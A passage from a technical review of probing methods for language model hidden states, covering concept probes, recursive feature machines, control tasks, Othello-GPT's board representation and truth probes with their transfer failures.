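| Concept | Texts | Llama-3-8B, layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, layer 15 |
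|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 11,854 | 81% | 91% | 92% | 89% |
| Investigation | 8,296 | 83% | 90% | 92% | 89% |
| Democracy | 10,270 | 79% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Envy | 15,350 | 84% | 95% | 94% | 90% |

At layer 0, accuracy was close to 50%, as expected, since nearly every text ends in a punctuation mark. After one layer, it was about 80%. One round of attention can do little more than gather information from the earlier words, so a rough mixture of those words must be enough for much of the task.

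The researchers ran no separate text baseline such as word counts, but their ambition probe on the averaged layer-0 embeddings of all the tokens comes close to one. It reached 87% accuracy, compared with 92% for the best last-token result in the table. With about 2,400 test texts, that gap is too large to be luck, and it represents a drop in errors of more than a third. The model's layers therefore make ambition easier to read, but most of the accuracy above chance was already available from the words, and a good sentence encoder might close the remaining gap. The researchers also didn't hold out cue words, so they haven't shown that the probes would recognize ambition from clues that were not in the training texts.

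The labels are another reason for caution. The democracy probe agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 96% of test texts, while GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on only 92% of a different sample. Dropping pairs with matching labels probably removed some of GPT-4o's mistakes, but a probe could also score well by learning patterns in how GPT-4o writes and labels texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test texts come from the same generator and prompts, so the test scores may overstate how well the probes work on other texts.

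Scherbakov and colleagues tested this by building difference-of-means vectors from one language model's stories and using them to classify another's. The median AUROC for each of the three probed models was between 0.993 and 0.998, and it was at least as high for a language or genre they had left out. One generator's style is therefore unlikely to explain their results, although both generators followed the same instructions.

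### What larger probes added

Abdelwahab and colleagues also asked how complex a probe needs to be, measured by its number of parameters. All their probes were linear. To shrink a probe, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They computed these directions from the hidden states of the templates, kept the first few, and trained the probe on each text's position along them.

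At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the ambition probe was 74% accurate with 20 parameters, 78% with 40, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. More parameters sometimes lowered accuracy. For democracy at layer 1, it fell from 88% with 80 parameters to 79% with 4,096, probably because the larger probe overfitted its roughly 7,200 training texts.

The researchers take the good accuracy of small probes as a sign that the concept is in the hidden states and not in the probe. This is reasonable, but a probe with 80 parameters is less able to memorise and also can't use any direction along which ordinary sentences vary little. If ambition lies partly along such directions, the drop from 91% to 80% reflects lost information rather than less memorising. The experiment also can't show whether a nonlinear probe would have done better than 91%.

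As a further control, they trained probes on random labels, or on hidden states from random tokens, and tested them on the real test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% everywhere. This control is too weak to support their conclusion that the probes are not learning the concepts themselves, because even a classifier powerful enough to work out ambition from the raw words would score 50% after training on random labels.

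### One word at a time

For the tracking experiment, the researchers needed stories in which ambition comes and goes at known points. The procedure for Llama-3-8B was as follows.

1. GPT-4o wrote a story of three ten-sentence paragraphs without any ambition. It then joined the paragraphs with two linking sentences that implied ambition, so the concept appeared only in sentences 11 and 22 of 32. The researchers checked every sentence with the GPT-4o labeller and rejected stories that contained the forbidden stems. This gave 50 stories per concept.
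2. They ran each story through the model and took the hidden state of every word's last token at layer 13. Since attention only runs backwards, this hidden state is the same as if the story had stopped at that word.
3. They applied the ambition probe from the short texts without retraining it. A score above 0.5 counted as "present".
4. They lined up the 50 stories sentence by sentence, averaged the scores at each word position and smoothed the result over ten words.

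The averaged curve rises above 0.5 in both linking sentences and falls below it when the next paragraph begins. In another example, one part of a sentence implies ambition and another implies investigation, and each concept's probe responds to the part that implies it. The probes can thus track a concept through texts much longer than those used in training.

The curve is least steady at the start of sentences. Abdelwahab and colleagues attribute this to the meaning of a sentence not yet being clear after a few words, and to sentences differing in length, so that the first positions contain words from fewer stories. A third possible reason is that the probe was trained on the final tokens of complete texts, which are mostly punctuation marks, but is applied here to words in the middle of a sentence.

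Averaging over 50 stories also hides the probe's mistakes in individual stories. The researchers plot how the scores are spread in each part of the stories, but they don't report a false alarm rate, which matters a lot when so few sentences are positive. If the probe mislabelled 9% of sentences, as it did with short texts at layer 15, each story would produce on average 1.8 correct detections and 2.7 false alarms, so most of the sentences it flagged would be false alarms.

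The choice of layer probably also makes the curve look better. The researchers picked layer 13 because it separated the linking sentences from the rest most clearly in these same 50 stories. The best layers for investigation, democracy and envy in the same model were 31, 7 and 10.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a running average of all the hidden states so far, and the rise and fall disappeared. They argue from this that the model does more than a bag-of-words classifier could. But the running average was bound to fail, because it gives each new sentence so little weight. If every sentence has 20 words, the first linking sentence makes up only 9% of the 220 words read by its end, and the second less than 5%. A fairer comparison would average the layer-0 embeddings over the current sentence alone. Since such averages reached 87% on the short texts, they might well track the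 concept too.

The probe's score falls after each linking sentence, though a character who wants to win a championship presumably still wants it two sentences later, when she is making tea. The low score suggests that the probe measures whether the current sentence expresses ambition, not whether the model has stored the fact that the character is ambitious. That is useful for monitoring, but it is a narrower result than the word "thinking" in the paper's title implies.

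### Nonlinear fitting and many layers at once

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) combine all the layers so that they don't have to pick one. They also use a nonlinear method, the recursive feature machine, to find the directions that matter in each layer.

The machine starts with a kernel predictor, which scores a new hidden state z by its similarity to the training examples x₁, …, xₙ:

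f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ), where K(z, x) = exp(−√((z − x)ᵀM(z − x)) / s).

The constant s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. At first M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally. The machine then repeats two steps. It fits the weights α to the labels, and it computes the gradient of f at every training example, which shows how the prediction would change if each number in the hidden state changed slightly. The new M is the average of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose:

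M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

If each hidden state had only two numbers and the predictor depended only on the first, every gradient would have the form (g, 0), and M would have the average of g² in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, two examples that differ only in the second number would count as identical. M works the same way in thousands of dimensions, stretching the space along directions that affect the prediction and shrinking it along the others.

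The top eigenvectors of M, the directions it stretches most, become the layer's concept vectors. Beaglehole and colleagues project the last token's hidden state onto these vectors at every layer and train a final predictor on the combined results. If that predictor is linear regression, the whole detector is still a weighted sum of hidden-state numbers from every layer, and the nonlinear part only helps to choose the weights.

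They tested the method on seven benchmark tasks for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a model), harmful or toxic content, and truthfulness. The table shows accuracy on the four hallucination tasks with Llama-3.1-8B. The first task uses answers to questions, and the second applies the directions learned from the first to other kinds of response. The FAVA task is to detect whether a text contains at least one hallucination, and the HaluEval-Wild task is to identify which of six types of risky query a user has sent. RFM stands for recursive feature machine. Logistic regression is the linear probe described earlier, while linear regression fits a weighted sum directly to the labels.

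| Method | HaluEval, questions | HaluEval, general | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer, linear regression | 92.0% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| Best layer, logistic regression | 92.8% | 71.0% | 57.8% | 67.9% |
| Best layer, RFM | 91.6% | 82.0% | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| All layers, linear regression only | 92.9% | 84.0% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| All layers, logistic regression only | 93.5% | 81.8% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
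| All layers, RFM then linear regression | 93.7% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 63.7% |
| All layers, RFM only | 93.8% | 83.7% | 68.4% | 64.5% |

Combining layers raised accuracy for every method on the first three tasks, by as much as 10.8 points, but lowered it on HaluEval-Wild. Once the layers were combined, replacing linear regression with RFM, a nonlinear method, in each layer added less, between 0 and 2.3 points. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the results varied by about four points or more between random splits of the data, so the small differences there mean little.

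Results on the other three benchmarks are similar. Beaglehole and colleagues report these as F1, the harmonic mean of the share of positives that the detector finds and the share of its alarms that are correct. With Llama-3.3-70B, the best detector of toxic chats used linear regression throughout and had an F1 of 0.754. For truthfulness, single-layer RFM scored 0.909 and single-layer linear regression 0.907. RFM had a large advantage only in detecting harmful requests to AI agents, where it scored 0.850 at a single layer and linear regression scored 0.669. Combining layers raised plain linear regression to 0.825, so if a linear probe does badly at one layer, it seems sensible to add more layers before giving up on linear methods.

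Beaglehole and colleagues also compared their detectors with GPT-4o, prompted to judge the texts. On HaluEval's questions, GPT-4o was right 65.2% of the time and the best detector 93.8%. They see this as further evidence that models' internal states contain information that their answers leave out. But the comparison is uneven, because the detectors were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark and could pick up its conventions. On a benchmark of toxic chats, a text classifier trained for that benchmark scored an F1 of 0.772, higher than every detector.

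The HaluEval detectors used more than a thousand labelled prompts, but the method can work with as few as 64 per concept. A direction found from so few examples can classify well and still be unstable. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this for difference of means. With eight stories on each side, the median AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93, but two vectors from separate samples had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine similarity rose above 0.9. Recursive feature machines may need more or fewer examples to find a stable direction, but a high score from 64 prompts does not by itself show that the direction is stable.

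### From four concepts to hundreds

In February 2026 the journal *Science* published a larger study by the same group, covering 512 concepts. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists five classes of concept: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful), preferences for places (Boston) and personas (Ada Lovelace). For "conspiracy theorist", the group trained recursive feature machines on 100 prompts clearly about conspiracies and 100 others. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor. The group could not test closed models such as Claude.

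The group used 512 concepts for steering, which means changing the hidden states so that the model's answers express a concept more or less strongly. The number is therefore not a result about detection. It is also little evidence about unnamed concepts, since prompts "clearly related" to conspiracies may well mention conspiracies.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested detection for all 1,036 of their concept pairs on text not written for the purpose. They scored samples of 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text, took the 128 highest-ranked candidates for each side of each pair, and had another language model check whether the marked words expressed the concept. In each of the three model families, every pair had at least one confirmed example, and about nine pairs in ten had 64 or more. High scores are therefore often right, but checking only the top candidates can't show how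 many examples the vectors missed. Pairs about programming, such as safe memory access versus memory errors, were among those with the fewest confirmed examples, perhaps because the samples contained little text about them.

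## Othello boards and parts of speech: how powerful the classifier may be

A probe may detect ambition because the language model has computed something like ambition, or because the probe itself has assembled the concept from clues in the hidden state. A linear probe is less likely to assemble the concept itself, but it can miss one that the model has computed. Experiments on grammar and on a board game illustrate both problems.

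### Random labels for words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. It used part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe predicts a word's grammatical category from its hidden state. The category isn't always clear from the word alone. For example, "run" is a verb in "They run races" and a noun in "The run tires them".

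A control task replaces the real categories with random ones. The researcher draws a category once for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and gives it to every occurrence of that word. With only three categories, the labels might be:

| | They | run | races | The | run | tires | them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | other | verb | noun | other | noun | verb | other |
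| Control task | noun | other | verb | verb | other | noun | other |

In the real task, the probe can use whatever the hidden states of verbs have in common. In the control task, words with the same label have nothing else in common, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. It can only guess the labels of words that were not in the training texts. If 96% of the words in the test texts also occur in the training texts, and guessing is right for a fifth of the others, the expected control accuracy is at most 96.8%.

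The shuffled-label run in the cat experiment differs from a control task because it gives each text its own random label. Nothing in those labels carries over from training to testing, so every probe should score at chance. In a control task, each word keeps its label from training to testing, so a probe that memorises well gets a high score.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 categories.

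| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the random one. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise so many arbitrary labels could also have memorised each word's usual category. Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removed much of this capacity and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help. Even the linear probe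 memorised many of the random labels, which is less surprising given that it has about 46,000 weights, one for each combination of category and hidden-state number.

Linear methods did less well on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The closest equivalent of a linear probe, which multiplies the hidden states of two words through a matrix, was 89.0% accurate with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that detecting some information about sentence structure may require a nonlinear probe, even if that probe is less selective.

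Selectivity also changed Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but the second layer was more selective because control accuracy fell further, from 71.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that the word itself is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to guess the part of speech. Results from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors support this explanation. Real accuracy there was 96.3% and control accuracy was 75.7%, so the words themselves are enough for most of the score.

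These figures also reveal a weakness of the method. Control accuracy ranged from 65% to 76% for the same kind of probe, so it depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar objection, arguing that if control accuracy came only from the probe, the probe should learn the random labels whatever hidden states it receives. The paper's own probe, which prompts the language model instead of using a separate classifier, was 74.48% accurate on random categories. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

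Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends selectivity as a check on high accuracy. The survey describes the control as random labels for "inputs", which needs care when the inputs are whole texts, because giving each text a random label makes the control a shuffled-label run. Every probe then scores about 50% on the control, and selectivity is accuracy minus 50 percentage points. For a cat probe, the control would have to assign random labels to something that recurs across sentences, such as the main verb.

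### A board that is missing from the input

Part of speech is fairly easy for a classifier to predict because most words have a usual category. A board game position depends on the whole sequence of moves, so it is a better test of whether a model has computed something.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game.

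In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in an Othello game from a list of earlier ones. The model has 8 layers, 512 numbers in each hidden state, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The move lists contain no colours, boards or rules.

After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

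They then trained probes to predict, from the hidden state at the latest move, whether each square was black, white or empty. The control was an untrained copy of the network with random weights. The table gives accuracy at the best layer.

| Probe | Trained network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 98.3% | 74.6% |

Always answering "empty" would be right 53% of the time. Both probes did better than this on the random network, because even random weights preserve some information about which moves occurred. But adding a hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by only 1.3 points on the random network, compared with 18.7 on the trained one. If the nonlinear probe could work out the board from any mixture of past moves, it should have done much better on the random network.

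This control is useful because it keeps the task and the probe the same and changes only the model. However, the trained network may still only arrange the moves in a convenient form, leaving the probe to do the last step of working out the board. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the hidden states and observed which moves the model then predicted.

1. They chose a position and one disc whose colour they wanted to change.
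2. They adjusted the latest move's hidden state in small steps to make the nonlinear probe report the new colour.
3. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the original board.
4. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it missed.

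The model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it, when judged against the altered board. In a second set of 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model cannot have memorised continuations for those boards, so these results are strong evidence that it computes the board and uses it to choose moves.

### "Mine" and "yours"

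Li and colleagues' linear probe performed poorly, so they concluded that the model's representation of the board seemed "nonlinear in an essential way". That conclusion was wrong, or at least depended on the choice of labels. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports finding a linear representation in about 20 hours of work.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe's best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% of a nonlinear probe with the old labels.

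A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Then the disc's colour is the product m × t, where +1 means black:

| Turn | Owner of the disc | m | t | m × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
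| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Player about to move | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the hidden state contains m and t along separate directions. A linear probe computes w₁m + w₂t + b. The scores of the two black cases add up to 2b, as do those of the two white cases. The probe therefore can't give both black cases a positive score and both white cases a negative one. A linear probe can detect "mine" because that label depends only on m.

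This also explains the earlier accuracy of 75% to 80%. A probe that recognises every empty square but guesses the colour of every disc would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the other 47%, or about 76% in total. The linear probe had probably learned which squares were occupied but very little about colour.

The new labels do a very small part of the model's computation for it, because they take into account whose turn it is. That normally depends only on whether the number of moves so far is odd or even, and it gives no information about any particular square. A linear probe trained only on black's turns could also use the labels "black" and "white" successfully, because the player to move is then the same in every example.

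The new labels make sense for this model, since the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the attention mechanism that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. To test the directions they had found with probes, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states, without the gradual adjustment that Li and colleagues needed. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

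The model's internal board does not, however, fully explain its moves. In the second half of games, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing the internal board still worked in these positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have several ways to find legal moves, including simpler ones that are good enough when few empty squares remain.

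Other models trained on Othello give similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that in deeper networks the board generally became easier to read with a linear classifier at later layers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in much the same way.

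Nanda and colleagues warn more generally against "projecting our preconceptions". A model may not represent an Othello board by colour, even if that seems the obvious way to describe it. Their example is a network that predicts gravity. Gravity depends on the square of the distance between two objects, so the network might store the square. A linear probe would then fit distance poorly but squared distance perfectly.

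Linear probes for concepts in ordinary text could fail in the same way. Suppose a dialogue implies that Anna envies Ben, and the model represents envy relative to whoever is speaking. A linear probe for "Anna is envious" would then have to combine the speaker's envy with the speaker's identity, which is the same problem as combining m with t. A probe for "the speaker is envious" might succeed on the same hidden states. A failed linear probe therefore shows only that this label isn't linearly readable at this layer and token.

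### When the concept is a distance

In 2026, BlueDot gave entrants in its competition *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* a network that predicts eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At one layer, the network represented seven of the features linearly, but its designers had made the eighth hard to read. The entrants' tasks were to find the eighth feature, explain how the network represented it, and then train a network with an even stranger representation.

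According to solutions published on the forum LessWrong, the feature is whether a text mentions a country. The layer in question represents each text as 64 numbers. Logistic regression on these numbers separated texts with and without a country with an AUROC of 0.487, no better than guessing, while a network with one hidden layer reached 0.987. For the other seven features, the two methods differed by at most 0.001. The model clearly had the information about countries, since its final answers about them were about 96% accurate.

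The solvers found texts that mention a country in the middle of a region, with the other texts further out on opposite sides. A small example with two numbers, x and y, shows why a linear probe fails on this arrangement. Put four positive texts near the centre and four negative texts further away:

- positive: (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5)
- negative: (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2)

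A linear probe gives each text the score w₁x + w₂y + b. Each point has a partner in the same group directly opposite it across the centre, so the weighted terms cancel and both groups have an average score of b. The difference-of-means direction is therefore zero. Any line with all four positive points on one side also has at least two negative points on that side, so it classifies at most six of the eight points correctly. The AUROC is 0.5 in every direction, because whenever a positive point scores higher than a negative one, the positive point's partner scores lower than the negative point's partner.

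The distance from the centre solves the problem at once. The value of x² + y² is 0.25 for every positive text and 4 for every negative one, so any cut-off between them works. A nonlinear probe can do much the same with only four hidden units:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) = |x| + |y|.

This sum is 0.5 for the positive texts and 2 for the negative ones. A probe given x² and y² as extra inputs would also succeed, and it would still compute a weighted sum of its inputs. A researcher can therefore sometimes fix a linear probe by changing its inputs rather than its labels.

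One solver also confirmed that the puzzle network used this distance. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer to "country" in 82.1% of cases, and moving texts with a country outwards changed it to "no country" in 99.2%. The answers for the other seven features changed in about 1% of cases.

The feature was hidden at only one layer. In another solution, a linear probe for countries had an accuracy of 0.99 one layer earlier, 0.43 at that layer and 0.96 one layer later, so running a linear probe at every layer would have found the feature. But the puzzle doesn't show how often ordinary language models store concepts this way, because BlueDot chose an unusual network on purpose.

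### Small probes or strong ones

Researchers who favour simple probes want a probe's success to reflect what the model represents rather than what the probe has learned to compute. Anything a linear probe can extract is also easy for the model's later layers to extract, because they begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state. A linear probe also provides a direction that researchers can add to the hidden state or remove from it, as in the Othello experiments.

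Researchers who favour powerful probes want a probe's failure to show that the hidden states don't encode the concept. Pimentel and colleagues would always pick the best-performing probe, and see no real difference between a probe learning the task and hidden states encoding the answer.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. The ideal classifier for a control task is a lookup table that stores the label of every word from training and guesses the rest, so favouring selective probes means favouring probes that memorise badly. People memorise words too, and they ask why a measure of linguistic knowledge should penalise memorisation.

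Hewitt and Liang noticed that their nonlinear probe often labelled words in names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns when the correct label was singular. They suspected that ELMo had no such category and that the probe had created it by combining separate signs of a plural and of a name. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the nonlinear probe made fewer mistakes overall, so researchers who use it are less likely to misjudge what the model has learned.

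But their own experiment shows how hard it is to establish absence. They took hidden states from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and trained 50 probes of different sizes to predict part of speech in each of eleven languages, keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the tags carried 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 bits with fastText, so context added very little.

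In six languages, BERT only matched fastText or did slightly worse. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Yet BERT's hidden states must contain the information in the fastText vectors, since in principle they identify the word, and the word determines its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the limited training data. If the best of 50 networks can miss information that must be present, a strong probe's failure to find ambition or envy in a few thousand texts doesn't prove that the hidden states lack those concepts.

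Two proposals from 2020 remove the need to choose a single probe size. *Pareto Probing* reports accuracy and complexity together, and discards a probe if another is both simpler and more accurate. This rule would discard the full-size democracy probe at layer 1 in the previous section, because a much smaller probe was more accurate.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead uses a score that counts memorisation against the probe. The score is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the hidden states, using a message that describes the probe and then corrects its errors. Memorising random labels for 10,000 words takes about 55,000 bits if all 45 categories are equally likely, whereas describing a direction shared by all verbs takes far fewer. The paper applies this measure to a large nonlinear probe that Hewitt and Liang had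 found unselective, and reports that the probe's size does not need tuning.

For unnamed concepts, it seems best to start with a linear probe at every layer, because its success is easier to interpret. If it fails, a small nonlinear probe is worth trying on both the trained model and a randomly initialised copy. Much higher accuracy on the trained model, as in Othello, would suggest that the model has done most of the computation, and that a linear probe might succeed with a better label. If the nonlinear probe does as well on the random copy, it is probably computing the answer from the words.

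## Truth: whether a probe still works on new kinds of text

Changing "Chicago" to "Toronto" makes the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" true. A probe that labels both versions correctly probably relies on knowledge from the model's weights.

A truth probe can also score well by detecting something else that correlates with truth in its training sentences. A held-out set from the same collection has the same correlation, so it won't expose the problem. Researchers therefore run transfer tests, training a probe on one kind of text and testing it on another. Truth probes have passed some of these tests almost perfectly and failed others completely.

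### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built datasets of simple, uncontroversial statements. Each dataset keeps to one topic and one sentence pattern:

| Dataset | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) | about 1,500 |
| Spanish words | The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". (false) | 354 |
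| Larger than | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true) | 1,980 |
| Smaller than | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. (false) | 1,980 |

They also negated the city and Spanish statements with "not", joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or", and borrowed three messier collections from earlier work. Some of the labels in these collections are unclear, such as the one for "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable".

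The models were the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. For the 13 billion parameter model, the probes used the hidden state of the final full stop at layer 15. In the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger" and "smaller" number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish words. The two datasets have different sentence patterns and almost no words in common, so the probes can't have succeeded by memorising words.

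Transfer was generally better in the larger models, and Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models have a more general representation of truth. They point out that a larger model should know more facts, but that this doesn't imply that one direction will separate true from false across different topics.

### Why the fitting method can matter

Difference of means transferred about as well as logistic regression in the two larger models, but not in the smallest. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth, even when it classifies the training data perfectly.

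Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one adds (−1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as formality, adds (z, z), where z varies between statements. The hidden state is then (1 + z, z) for a true statement and (−1 + z, z) for a false one.

The difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. It gives a true statement a score of 2(1 + z), which has the wrong sign when z is below −1. Logistic regression can avoid these mistakes by using the direction (1, −1), because the two copies of z cancel and leave a score of 1 or −1.

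In another dataset, something else might change only the second number, by an amount y. Logistic regression's score then becomes 1 − y or −1 − y, while the difference-of-means score stays the same. So logistic regression is better on the original dataset but could be worse on a new one. For the same reason, Marks and Tegmark applied the covariance correction w = Σ⁻¹d only to held-out statements from the training dataset, and used plain d everywhere else. Directions from difference of means also affected the models' answers more in most of their intervention experiments.

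### True text and probable text

Since language models learn to predict text, a probe meant to detect truth might only detect probable text. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave it was 0.85 in the city dataset and 0.95 for the Spanish words.

Negation reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, even though that makes the statement false. The correlations were −0.63 for negated city statements and −0.89 for negated Spanish ones.

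Marks and Tegmark therefore created a control dataset called "likely". It contains 10,000 texts that an earlier LLaMA model generated and that make no factual claims. Each text ends in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable, so probes trained on the dataset learn to detect probable text. These probes were accurate on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

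The "likely" texts are fragments that look nothing like the factual statements. If a probe trained on them had failed only because the format changed, it would have scored about 50%. A score well below 50% suggests that the probe still detected probability, but that the more probable statements tended to be false. Probes trained on factual statements didn't show this pattern overall, so they must use something besides probability.

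*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a transformer with a single layer to offer one explanation of why a model trained to predict text would represent truth. In the transformer's training data, true statements appear together, and so do false ones. Information about whether the earlier text is true therefore helps predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. If real models learn this separation for the same reason, their "truth" direction may partly reflect how reliable a text seems, not only whether a statement is true.

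### A country that predicts the label

Probability is a cue in almost every dataset, but the way researchers assemble a dataset can also create a cue. For example, China has many large cities, so if a researcher paired each city once with its own country and once with a country picked uniformly at random from a list, most statements that mention China would be true.

Imagine 100 training statements, half of them about China. Each hidden state has one number for truth, which is 0.5 for true and −0.5 for false, and one for the country, which is 1 for China and −1 otherwise. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 1.6), which gives these scores:

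| Statement | Training texts | Reversed test texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, China | 45 | 5 | 2.1 |
| False, China | 5 | 45 | 1.1 |
| True, other country | 5 | 45 | −1.1 |
| False, other country | 45 | 5 | −2.1 |

With a cut-off of zero, the probe labels every statement about China true and every other statement false. It's right on 90 of the 100 training texts, and would do equally well on a held-out set with the same balance. On the reversed test set, where most statements about China are false, it's right on 10. It would score 50% on a set with equal numbers of true and false statements for each country.

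The probe fails even though the hidden states contain a perfect truth signal. If that signal were as strong as the country signal, with values of 1 and −1, the direction would be (2, 1.6) and every statement's score would have the correct sign. So how much a cue damages a probe depends on the balance of the training data and on how strongly the model represents the cue.

Marks and Tegmark avoided this problem by choosing the country for each false statement in proportion to how often it appeared in the true ones. China then appeared about as often in false statements as in true ones.

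### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained some of the first truth probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes failed on statements containing "not". In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) put the loss of accuracy on new kinds of text at roughly 20%.

Marks and Tegmark saw part of the reason in the 13-billion-parameter model. In its early layers, true and false city statements separated in one direction, and their negations separated in the opposite direction. In later layers, the two directions were first at right angles and then lined up. They suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated, so this feature would be present in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the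 false statement "Paris is not in France".

Training on both versions should help, because association then no longer predicts the label. It did, mostly on the negated Spanish statements. Adding the "smaller than" dataset to the "larger than" dataset in training also improved average transfer, although neither resembles most of the test sets.

### XORs of unrelated features

"Close association" is an example of a more general problem. The XOR (exclusive or) of two yes-or-no features is "yes" if exactly one of them is. Close association is the XOR of truth and negation, because a city is associated with the country in a statement if the statement is true or contains "not", but not both.

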